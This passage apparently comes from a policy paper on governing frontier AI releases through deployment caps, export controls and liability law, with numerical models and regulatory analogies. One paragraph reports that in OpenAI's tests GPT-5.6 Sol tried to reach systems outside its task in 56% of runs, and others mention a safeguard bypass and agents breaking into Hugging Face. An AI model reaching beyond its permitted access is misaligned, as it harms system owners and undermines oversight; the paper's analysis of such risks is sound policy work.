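The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argued for the government that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic says the flaws were minor and already known. In its own tests, every other model it tried could write the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, the suspension did very little to hinder attackers, who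 could have got the same help from other models.

The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June, it approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department's letter removed the licence requirement for named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the government lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned the next day.

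By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, warn it promptly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

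The order worked somewhat like a conditional cap set at zero, since Anthropic did additional safety work before it could sell the model again. But a conditional cap encourages safety spending before release only if the developer knows the condition in advance, and Anthropic learned of the government's concern after the launch. The episode does support one assumption behind the two-stage rule, that a developer can withdraw a model quickly while it controls the weights. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were affected.

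### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

On 26 June, the day the government partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, that it had told the government who was taking part, and that it planned a general release in the coming weeks. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but the order to Anthropic two weeks earlier had given any developer good reason to agree to such a request.

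OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-6 Astra, under its own rules. On 7 August, the company said it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. A model is rated critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

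OpenAI planned to give most customers a version that refuses dangerous requests. The advanced cyber capabilities would go first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. When the rollout began on 3 September, even the general version went first to vetted participants in the wider Daybreak programme. Other users complained, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

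OpenAI based the release on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated an evaluation like one in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach systems outside its task in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. These results are relevant evidence, but OpenAI both ran the tests and decided what result was good enough.

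A limit that a company sets for itself can also suit its business. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so vetted defenders were among the customers it most wanted. A self-imposed limit is weakest where safety and revenue conflict, because the company can remove it without outside approval.

| Restricted model | Who set the limit | Who could use the model at first | What followed |
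|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | About 50 organisations | About 150 more from June |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Department | Foreign nationals barred, in practice nobody | Partial approval on 26 June, controls lifted on 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small group of partners | General release planned within weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | Vetted participants | Broader access promised, with cyber capabilities still restricted |

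### Who can restrict a release

In the United States, the Commerce Department has shown that it can stop a release through export control law, although the legal basis is uncertain. Rozenshtein explains that the department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

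Export controls fit a model's weights best, because someone who obtains the weights can run the model anywhere. But customers of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. Rozenshtein doubts that such remote access counts as an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

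The Harvard Law Review finds that the provisions cited in the letter are a poor fit for the order. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order applied to all foreign nationals. The regulations also exempt some widely available software, which might have given Anthropic a defence.

Even with a firm legal basis, export control would be a poor way to implement a deployment cap. It regulates transfers to foreigners, so it can't limit how many Americans use a model or how many tokens they consume. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users.

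The US government has a separate procedure for testing models before release, but can't use it to block a release. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

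An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to an analysis by the consultancy BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A longer period gives testers more time to find problems, but the order gives them no power to act if they find a serious one. The government has to persuade the developer or use some other law, as it did with Fable 5 ten days later.

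Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, and that the order against it didn't meet that standard. Rozenshtein similarly argues that Congress should define the standards and procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off.

The European Commission could in principle use its power to restrict a model's availability under the EU AI Act as a deployment cap for the European market, but the Act doesn't specify the unit or level of a cap. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover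 or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early October 2026, the Commission had held these powers for two months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

### Caps on aircraft, bank assets and cars

Three US agencies have administered numerical limits on scale. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build, the Federal Reserve limited the size of the bank Wells Fargo, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces a ceiling on the number of vehicles that don't meet every federal safety standard.

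| | Boeing 737 MAX | Wells Fargo | Exempted vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A panel blew off an aircraft in flight in January 2024 | Widespread abuse of customers and weak internal controls | A maker applies to sell a design that doesn't meet a standard |
| Unit | Aircraft built per month | Total assets, averaged over two quarters | Vehicles sold per maker in any 12 months |
| Level | 38, raised to 42 in October 2025 | About $1.95 trillion, the total at the end of 2017 | 2,500 |
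| Duration | Almost 21 months at the first level | February 2018 to June 2025 | Up to two years per exemption, renewable |
| Condition for a higher limit | FAA reviews of production quality | Approved reforms, carried out and independently reviewed | A change in the law |
| Observed effect | Output fell below the cap for other reasons | Assets stayed flat while a rival's grew by more than half | Too few vehicles to measure deaths reliably |

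#### Boeing

The FAA announced on 24 January 2024 that it wouldn't let Boeing increase production of the 737 MAX until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control. Boeing then agreed to track six measures, including hours spent repairing faulty work and shortages of parts from suppliers. The cap started as a fixed limit and became one that the FAA could raise if quality improved.

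It is hard to tell how much the cap achieved. A rate of 38 a month allows 456 aircraft a year, but Boeing delivered only 265 737-family aircraft in 2024, down from 396 in 2023. The company had slowed its production lines to fix problems, and a strike stopped them for about seven weeks. For much of the year, the cap wasn't what limited production. It could still influence Boeing by making future growth depend on quality. This is a reason to judge a conditional cap by what the developer does to get it raised, as well as by how much it reduces output.

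#### Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve's order of 2 February 2018 let Wells Fargo keep operating but stopped its total assets from growing. To remove the limit, the bank had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get them approved, carry them out and pass an independent review, a process that took more than seven years.

The cap clearly restricted growth. Wells Fargo had about $1.93 trillion in assets at the end of 2024, slightly less than when the cap began, while JPMorgan Chase had grown from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion. The banks differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cap's effect. It also can't show whether the cap sped up the reforms, because Wells Fargo was under several other regulatory orders at the time.

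In April 2020, the Federal Reserve stopped counting certain emergency loans to businesses affected by the pandemic toward Wells Fargo's asset cap. The bank had to give the profit on those loans to the Treasury or to charities. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement if an emergency created a sudden need for a capped model. It would let the developer exceed the cap to serve hospitals, for example, without giving it a financial reason to seek more exceptions.

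Inflation also tightened the cap on the bank over the seven years it was in force, without the Federal Reserve having to change the dollar limit. Consumer prices rose by about 30% in that time, so the same limit ended up worth nearly a quarter less in real terms. A fixed cap on computing power, by contrast, loosens as algorithms improve.

#### Exempted vehicles

Under section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code, NHTSA can exempt a vehicle from a safety standard if, for example, it is at least as safe overall as an ordinary vehicle. An exemption on these grounds covers at most 2,500 vehicles per maker in any 12-month period. NHTSA granted the first exemption for a driverless vehicle to Nuro in February 2020. Nuro's small delivery vehicle carried no people, so it did not need mirrors for a driver. Nuro could deploy up to 5,000 of the vehicles over two years and had to report to NHTSA on how they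 performed.

A fleet this small gives limited evidence about rare harms. If 2,500 vehicles each drove 50,000 miles in a year, they would cover 125 million miles. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths would be about 1.5. A year with no deaths, or with three, would therefore be weak evidence about whether the vehicles were safer or more dangerous than average. The regulator has to rely on more frequent events, such as minor crashes, and the same is true of a small trial of an AI model.

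NHTSA also can't raise the ceiling when the evidence is good, because Congress wrote the number into law. In 2017, the House passed a bill that would have raised it in steps to 100,000, but the bill never became law. A statute for AI could avoid this problem by letting the regulator set the number and specifying the kind of evidence needed to change it.

Counting vehicles has the same weakness as counting AI customers. A driverless taxi can cover several times the distance of a private car, so 2,500 vehicles can do very different amounts of driving.

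#### New chemicals

When the Environmental Protection Agency lacks the information to judge a new chemical's risk, it can limit how much of the chemical a company makes. Its orders under section 5(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act sometimes set a production volume that the company may not exceed until it has submitted particular test results. This comes close to the adaptive sandbox. The company can begin earning revenue before it pays for expensive tests, and it never has to pay for them if the chemical doesn't sell. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories rather than from the chemical's users, though, so the volume limit mainly reduces exposure while the tests are outstanding.

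### What carries over to software

These agencies' practice of tying growth to reform should transfer to AI most easily. The Federal Reserve set out what Wells Fargo had to do before the cap would end, and an independent reviewer checked the work. A regulator could likewise ask a developer for secure storage of its weights, working safeguards and an outside audit before allowing more use. But the Wells Fargo cap took seven years to lift, and few AI models stay at the frontier for even one. A cap that lasted that long would have to apply to the developer and its successive models rather than a single model.

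Slowing production improves safety more directly for aircraft than for software. Workers assemble each aircraft separately and can forget a bolt, as happened before the accident in January 2024. A slower line gives them and the inspectors more time for each aircraft. Copies of an AI model are identical, so running fewer of them doesn't make any of them better, although it does give the developer's staff more time to monitor each customer. A cap on AI therefore has to improve safety through the evidence it produces, the conditions attached to it or the time it gives defenders.

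A cap is also easier to enforce on a physical product. A new aircraft takes many workers and suppliers to build and needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it, so Boeing would struggle to hide an extra one. An AI developer can start another thousand copies of a model in seconds, and only the computing they use is visible from outside. Metered chips, which Aguirre proposes, would give a regulator a check closer to the airworthiness certificate.

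Hosted software is much easier to repair than aircraft. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft, and mechanics had to inspect them one at a time. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer within hours and add its new classifier for all of them when the model returned. A developer loses this advantage once someone else has a copy of the weights, whereas an aircraft still needs permission to fly after it is sold.

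## How liability acts on care and scale

Unlike a deployment cap, which limits what a developer may do today, liability affects training, safety spending and release only by changing what the developer expects to pay later.

### From a claim to an incentive

A victim who sues must show that they suffered a harm the law recognises and that the model caused it. Under negligence, they must also show that the developer was careless. Under product liability, they must show that the model was defective. The court then sets the damages. The developer has to forecast these outcomes before it invests, and each step reduces the share of the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose victims can trace 60% of the harm to the model, courts find fault or a defect in 70% of those cases, and damages cover half of each loss. The developer then expects to pay for 21% of the harm.

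Causation is often hard to prove. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Several companies may also have contributed to the harm. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives wrong advice, the local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but it is legally unsettled whether the American company must pay too.

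The table shows what the developer in the running example does when it expects to pay for different shares of the harm, whether or not it was careful.

| Share of harm the developer expects to pay | Safety spending | Deployed scale *q* | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −50 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.9 | −40.5 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.94 | 13.6 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.85 | 15.4 |
| 100% | 8 | 0.7 | 16.5 |

The developer spends the 8 on safety if it expects to pay for more than about 12% of the harm, but it deploys at the right scale only if it expects to pay for all of it. Imperfect courts can therefore lead a developer to spend enough on safety and still deploy the model too widely.

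An optimistic developer responds too weakly to liability, as it does to a tax on realised harm. If the developer puts the probability of a catastrophe at a tenth of its true value, it acts as in the 10% row, even though the law would make it pay in full. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies that deploy most eagerly are those that most underestimate the danger.

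### Strict liability and negligence

Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability gives injurers the right incentives for both care and level of activity, while negligence does so only for care. One of his examples is a town's taxi drivers. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for the pedestrians they still hit, so fares leave out the cost of those accidents and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, drivers raise fares by the expected cost of the accidents, so passengers take fewer rides.

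If the developer in the running example could pay the full 5,000, it responds to strict liability as it would to a tax based on the actual risk. It expects to pay 100*q* without the safety programme and 30*q* with it, so it spends the 8 on the programme and chooses *q* = 0.7.

Suppose courts apply a negligence rule and treat the safety programme as reasonable care. A developer that spends the 8 on the programme then owes nothing for any harm that remains, so it expands to full scale. The last 0.3 of scale adds 4.5 of benefit and 9 of expected harm.

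| Rule | Safety spending | Deployed scale *q* | Developer's profit | Expected harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 1 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Negligence | 8 | 1 | 42 | 30 | 12 |
| Strict liability | 8 | 0.7 | 16.5 | 21 | 16.5 |

A negligence rule achieves most of the possible gain here because the safety programme is so effective. It would still do so if courts made a careless developer pay only for the harm that care would have prevented, which is 70*q*. A careless developer could then earn at most 4.5, compared with 42 for a careful one.

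Negligence does worse when courts can't see all the care that matters. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm that keeps using an old crane because nobody could easily prove that it needed a new one. Suppose 5 of the 8 pays for tests that leave written records, and the other 3 pays for staff to watch closely for misuse, which a court can hardly assess. If the tests alone reduce the expected harm to 60*q*, a developer under negligence spends only the 5 and deploys fully, and welfare is −15. Under strict liability, it spends the whole 8 because it would otherwise have to pay for the harm that monitoring prevents.

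A court that can't control scale can partly compensate by requiring more care than would otherwise be worthwhile. Suppose spending another 6 on safety would lower the remaining harm from 30*q* to 22*q*. At a scale of 0.7, this prevents 5.6 of harm and isn't worthwhile, but at full scale it prevents 8. If courts require it, welfare under negligence rises from 12 to 14. Shavell notes that combining negligence with a tax on the activity would correct scale directly, as the tax of 30 per unit does in the running example.

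When the victims are customers, a negligence rule can also produce the right scale, but only if customers know the risk. They bear the harm that careful developers don't prevent, so they consider it along with the price when deciding how much to use the product. If they underestimate the risk, they use the product too much. Under strict liability, the price already includes the expected damages, so customers' beliefs don't matter, at least for losses that money can compensate. This favours strict liability for harms that users tend to overlook.

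Strict liability works less well when victims can do a lot to prevent the harm. A hospital can reduce the damage from a cyberattack by updating its software and connecting fewer machines to the internet. If careless victims can't recover damages, the hospital will install the updates, but it will still have too little reason to limit its connections. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is better when the injurer's level of activity matters more than the victim's, as it probably does for a catastrophe that spreads far beyond the model's customers.

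Strict liability also adjusts to how harm grows with scale. The kind of rising tax that Kaplow and Shavell recommend requires a regulator to work out the schedule in advance, whereas damages are based on the harm that occurs. If expected harm is 100*q*² and no safety programme is available, a strictly liable developer stops at one-third of full scale. If one copy is enough to cause an expected harm of 100, the developer doesn't release the model, because the most it could earn is 50. The court doesn't have to know how harm grows with scale, but the developer still has to predict the harm correctly.

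### Investment before release

Negligence and strict liability both make the safety programme profitable, but they affect capability research differently. Suppose an improvement makes every use of the model 20% more valuable but raises the harm per unit by 50%, even with the safety programme. With no liability, or under negligence if the standard of care doesn't change, the improvement adds 10 to profit. Under strict liability, it lowers profit by about 1, so the developer would leave it out. If the same improvement added no danger, it would raise profit by about 9 under strict liability, so the rule doesn't discourage capability research in general.

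The rules also affect whether a developer trains the model at all. A developer will spend at most 50 on training if it expects no liability, 42 if it expects negligence and 16.5 if it expects strict liability. A project that costs 30 would therefore go ahead under negligence, although the finished model would be worth only 12 to society. Like a cap, strict liability would stop the project only if the developer knew about the rule before training.

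### When the model provider has to pay

Many people encounter a frontier model through another company's product, so the law has to decide whether the model's provider or that company pays for accidents. In Tsoy's main analysis, only the downstream businesses pay, and an extension makes the provider liable too. The result depends on whether the liability is new or only moves from one company to another.

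New liability makes someone pay for harm that nobody paid for before. Part of this cost is avoidable because more safety training would reduce it, which makes the training more valuable. The rest remains however much the companies invest. But liability also makes the whole supply chain less profitable, so the businesses sell less and use the model less, which reduces what they gain from making each use safer.

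In the model, safety investment rises or falls with the avoidable cost of accidents multiplied by the margin between the highest price any customer would pay and the costs that safety training can't reduce. Suppose new liability raises the avoidable cost by half. If the unavoidable part of the liability reduces the margin by 10%, the product rises by 35% and safety investment goes up. If it reduces the margin by 50%, the product falls by 25% and investment goes down. The two effects cancel when it reduces the margin by a third. A law that charges developers mainly for accidents they can't prevent could therefore reduce safety spending.

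If the law instead moves existing liability from the businesses to the provider, safety investment and profits stay the same. The provider raises its access fees by the cost it has taken on, and the businesses pay the higher fees with the money they no longer need for damages.

This second result assumes that companies bargain with full knowledge of the model's safety and can pay what they owe. In Shavell's analysis of restaurants, if diners know only how risky restaurants are on average, a restaurant with a cleaner kitchen can't charge more, so it has no reason to clean. This suggests that a travel agency that can't tell a safe model from an average one won't pay extra for safety either. In that case, moving liability to the provider would improve safety. Neither of Tsoy's results covers a catastrophe like the one in the running example.

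Strict liability reduces scale by raising prices, as with the taxi fares, so a developer that passes its liability costs on in fees doesn't defeat the purpose of liability. Passing costs on would be a problem only if the developer's payments didn't depend on how safe its model was.

### Liability law in the United States

Most current laws and proposals make a developer pay only if it was careless or its model was defective, so they mainly affect how much care developers take. The table includes the Future of Life Institute's model bill for US states, which Tsalidis sets out in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*.

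| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| US negligence | In force | Mainly care |
| US strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | In force, but doubtful for AI | Both, if a court applied it |
| US product liability | In force, but courts haven't settled whether AI models are products | Mainly care |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Proposal from July 2026 | Mainly care |
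| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products new to the market from 9 December | Mainly care, and scale to some extent |

Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that US negligence law already applies to frontier developers, because everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. The duty covers development as well as release. If researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes from a badly secured test, the developer may have to pay. Courts treat a breach of safety law or industry standards as strong evidence of carelessness, but complying with regulations isn't usually enough to protect a developer.

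Negligence liability could affect scale if a court found that releasing a model so widely was itself careless. The court would then be treating a narrower release as a precaution the developer should have taken. It would find it harder to say which of a million ordinary uses should not have happened.

The law is less clear about when a developer must pay for a customer's deliberate misuse. A court may excuse the developer if the misuse was unforeseeable, and states may disagree, as they have about gun manufacturers. A negligence rule can discourage a developer from investigating risks, because a victim could use records of what the developer knew to help prove carelessness.

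Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would act on scale, but it probably doesn't cover a widely used model. Shavell reports that US courts apply it only to activities that are uncommon and that remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care. An activity carried out by a single company can still count as common if it is pervasive in the community, as a gas company's pipelines are. Only a few companies train frontier models, but hundreds of millions of people use them. On this reasoning, a developer becomes more likely to escape strict liability as it deploys its model more widely, which is when control over scale matters most. Shavell found no other country that requires the activity to be uncommon, and argues that the United States should drop this requirement.

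The requirement doesn't apply to product liability, so it matters whether an AI model is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that courts had mostly not treated software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI. The ruling covered alleged defects in the app's design but not the ideas its characters expressed, and it doesn't bind other courts.

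#### Bills that would settle the question

Tsalidis's model bill would define every frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The bill has no legal force until a state enacts it. It covers general-purpose models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption of critical infrastructure if they operated without meaningful human control. The developer couldn't defend itself by saying the model had acted autonomously.

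A victim would still have to show that the model was defective. Courts would consider whether people could have stopped the model in time, how well the developer tested and secured it, and whether the developer limited access appropriately. Access limits include limits on how fast a customer can use the model, so the test of care would cover part of the decision about scale. The bill would not make the developer pay for harm that a model causes despite passing the test. In the running example, if the safety programme is enough to pass, the result is the same as under negligence.

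The bill requires developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years so that evidence is available. If a developer can't produce these records, the court may assume they would have hurt the developer's case. The developer, distributors and businesses that contributed to the harm would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. They could then divide the cost among themselves.

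Contracts that make other companies cover the developer's liability would be void. Tsoy's result suggests this ban might have little effect between large, well-informed companies, because the developer could raise its fees instead. It would matter more when the other company is too small to pay or can't judge the model's safety.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. It would act mainly on care because it bases liability largely on carelessness and defects. A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, S 358, would go further by making developers liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model, regardless of how careful the developers had been. For those injuries, it would act on both care and scale.

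### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, and many summaries still use that date, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it.

The directive treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by their updates or by a failure to supply necessary safety updates, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce their liability.

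The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove fault. A product is generally defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts will also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. This test depends on the product, not the developer's effort, so a careful developer may still have to pay. If the developer in the running example had to pay for half of the harm that remained after it spent the 8, it would choose a scale of 0.85, between the results under negligence and strict liability.

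Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product is defective if the company refuses. The presumption matters for AI because the developer usually holds the logs and test results that a victim would need.

The directive leaves out much of the harm that a frontier model could do. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. If 40% of the 5,000 in the running example fell within these limits, the developer would expect to pay at most 40% of the harm. That liability would be enough to make it spend the 8, but not enough to make it keep scale at 0.7.

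Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). The directive takes effect through national laws, and countries have moved at different speeds. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In late October, The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain as still at an early stage.

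According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September lets people harmed by AI systems claim directly from the defendant's insurer. It also lets courts presume causation unless the defendant disproves it.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by 26 October, members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving the rules.

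### Does liability deter useful releases?

Shavell argues that strict liability removes only the uses that aren't worth their risk, in reply to critics who say liability will keep useful models off the market. If a customer would pay 20 for a unit of use that does 30 of expected harm, society is better off without that use. In the running example, strict liability prevents the uses between 0.7 and 1, all of which are worth less than 30 per unit.

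This reply holds only if the developer receives the full benefit of its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that AI development may also benefit people who never pay for it, and that strict liability is more likely than negligence to discourage such work. Suppose each unit of scale brings outsiders a benefit of 20, for example because researchers publish discoveries made with the model. The best scale is then 0.9.

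| Rule | Deployed scale *q* | Welfare with an outside benefit of 20 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0.7 | 30.5 |
| Negligence | 1 | 32 |
| Strict liability with a subsidy of 20 per unit | 0.9 | 32.5 |

Negligence gives the better result here whenever the outside benefit is more than 15 per unit, which is half the remaining harm. Shavell accepts that strict liability alone can discourage an activity too much in such cases, and recommends adding a subsidy equal to the outside benefit. The government would have to estimate that benefit, which could be as hard as estimating the harm.

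Market power causes a similar problem because it already reduces scale. Under strict liability, a developer that has to charge every customer the same price would deploy at a scale of 0.35, which produces welfare of 10.4. Under negligence, it would deploy at 0.5, which produces welfare of 14.5. Shavell's result for sellers doesn't cover this case because it assumes competition.

The reply also holds only if damages match the harm. If courts blamed the model for accidents it didn't cause, or awarded too much, they could prevent worthwhile releases. A developer that expected to pay twice the harm would earn nothing even at its best scale, so it might withhold a model worth 16.5 to society. A developer especially averse to large losses might also withhold the model, because it would consider a 0.42% chance of owing 5,000 worse than owing 21 for sure.

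## Why liability falls short for very large harms

Strict liability produces the social optimum in the running example only if the developer can pay the full 5,000. Economists call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay all the damages a court could award. Shavell (2005) explains that judgment-proof people engage in the harmful activity too often and have too little reason to take care. His model describes individuals, but he expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms.

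### Harm larger than the developer's assets

A developer can't lose more than it owns. If its assets are 1,000, a catastrophe costs it 1,000 and the victims bear the other 4,000. It expects to pay 20*q* without the safety programme and 6*q* with it, so it still spends 8 on the programme, but it deploys at a scale of 0.94. If its assets are 500, it expects to pay only 10*q* without the programme and 3*q* with it. The programme saves it less than 8, so it spends nothing on safety and deploys at a scale of 0.9. The developer stops paying for the programme when its assets are below about 620.

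| Developer's assets | Strict liability: safety spending | Scale | Welfare | Negligence: safety spending | Scale | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 0.7 | 16.5 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.94 | 13.6 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.9 | −40.5 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.94 | −44.2 | 0 | 0.94 | −44.2 |

Negligence does much better than strict liability when assets are between about 420 and 620. Under strict liability, safety spending makes a developer with assets of 500 less likely to lose them. Under negligence, a careful developer keeps the 500 even if the catastrophe happens, so it has more to gain from taking care.

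Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives this as one reason to prefer negligence for frontier AI. He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that good safety practice offers some protection from bankruptcy, which they can't do under strict liability. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The table adds the expected costs, in millions of dollars.

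| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Risk of catastrophe | Regime plus developer's expected loss | Regime plus society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer picks the basic one. If courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, a developer under negligence adopts it, because its expected cost is then 50 rather than 60. Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but on his figures a developer that minimises its expected cost would choose the basic regime and risk losing everything rather than spend 200. Courts that required the comprehensive regime would therefore get less care than courts that required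 the advanced one.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking of the two rules when care costs money rather than effort, finding that strict liability then leads to more care. Victims can't collect money that has already been spent on safety, so they in effect pay for some of the safety spending of a developer facing bankruptcy. This effect is tiny in the running example, where spending the 8 would reduce what a developer with 500 can lose to 492, saving it about 0.05 on average. The effect matters more when accidents are likely and care uses up a large part of the developer's assets.

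A frontier developer with a high stock market value may still be unable to pay the victims of a catastrophe. Much of that value comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and those expectations could collapse after the catastrophe. A developer may also expect the government to rescue it.

### Insurance and optimistic developers

The law could require a developer to hold a minimum amount of assets before releasing a model. In the example, a minimum of 620 would be enough to make the safety programme worthwhile. But this requirement would also exclude a smaller developer whose model was worth releasing, unless that developer could find investors or a richer partner.

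Compulsory insurance lets a smaller developer meet the requirement without holding the full amount in assets. Suppose the developer with assets of 500 has to buy another 500 of cover, and the insurer bases the premium on the actual risk. The premium is 10*q* without the safety programme and 3*q* with it. Adding the developer's own exposure brings the totals to 20*q* and 6*q*, the same as for a developer with assets of 1,000. The developer therefore spends the 8 on the programme, and welfare rises from −40.5 to 13.6.

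This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the safety measures. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that compulsory insurance otherwise weakens the incentive to reduce risk, and may do worse than an asset requirement. Suppose the developer must insure the whole 5,000 and the insurer can't observe its safety work. The developer has no reason to spend the 8 on safety, so the insurer charges 100*q*, and no release is profitable. For a developer with assets of 500, welfare rises from −40.5 to zero, but for one with assets of 1,000, which would have spent the 8 without insurance, it falls from 13.6 to zero.

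A developer's optimism weakens the effect of liability even more when its assets are limited. A developer with assets of 1,000 that believes the risk is half its true size behaves like one with assets of 500 and spends nothing on safety. Insurance can also correct for this optimism, because the premium, like a tax on expected harm, is due in advance and doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs.

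#### When insurers reduce risk

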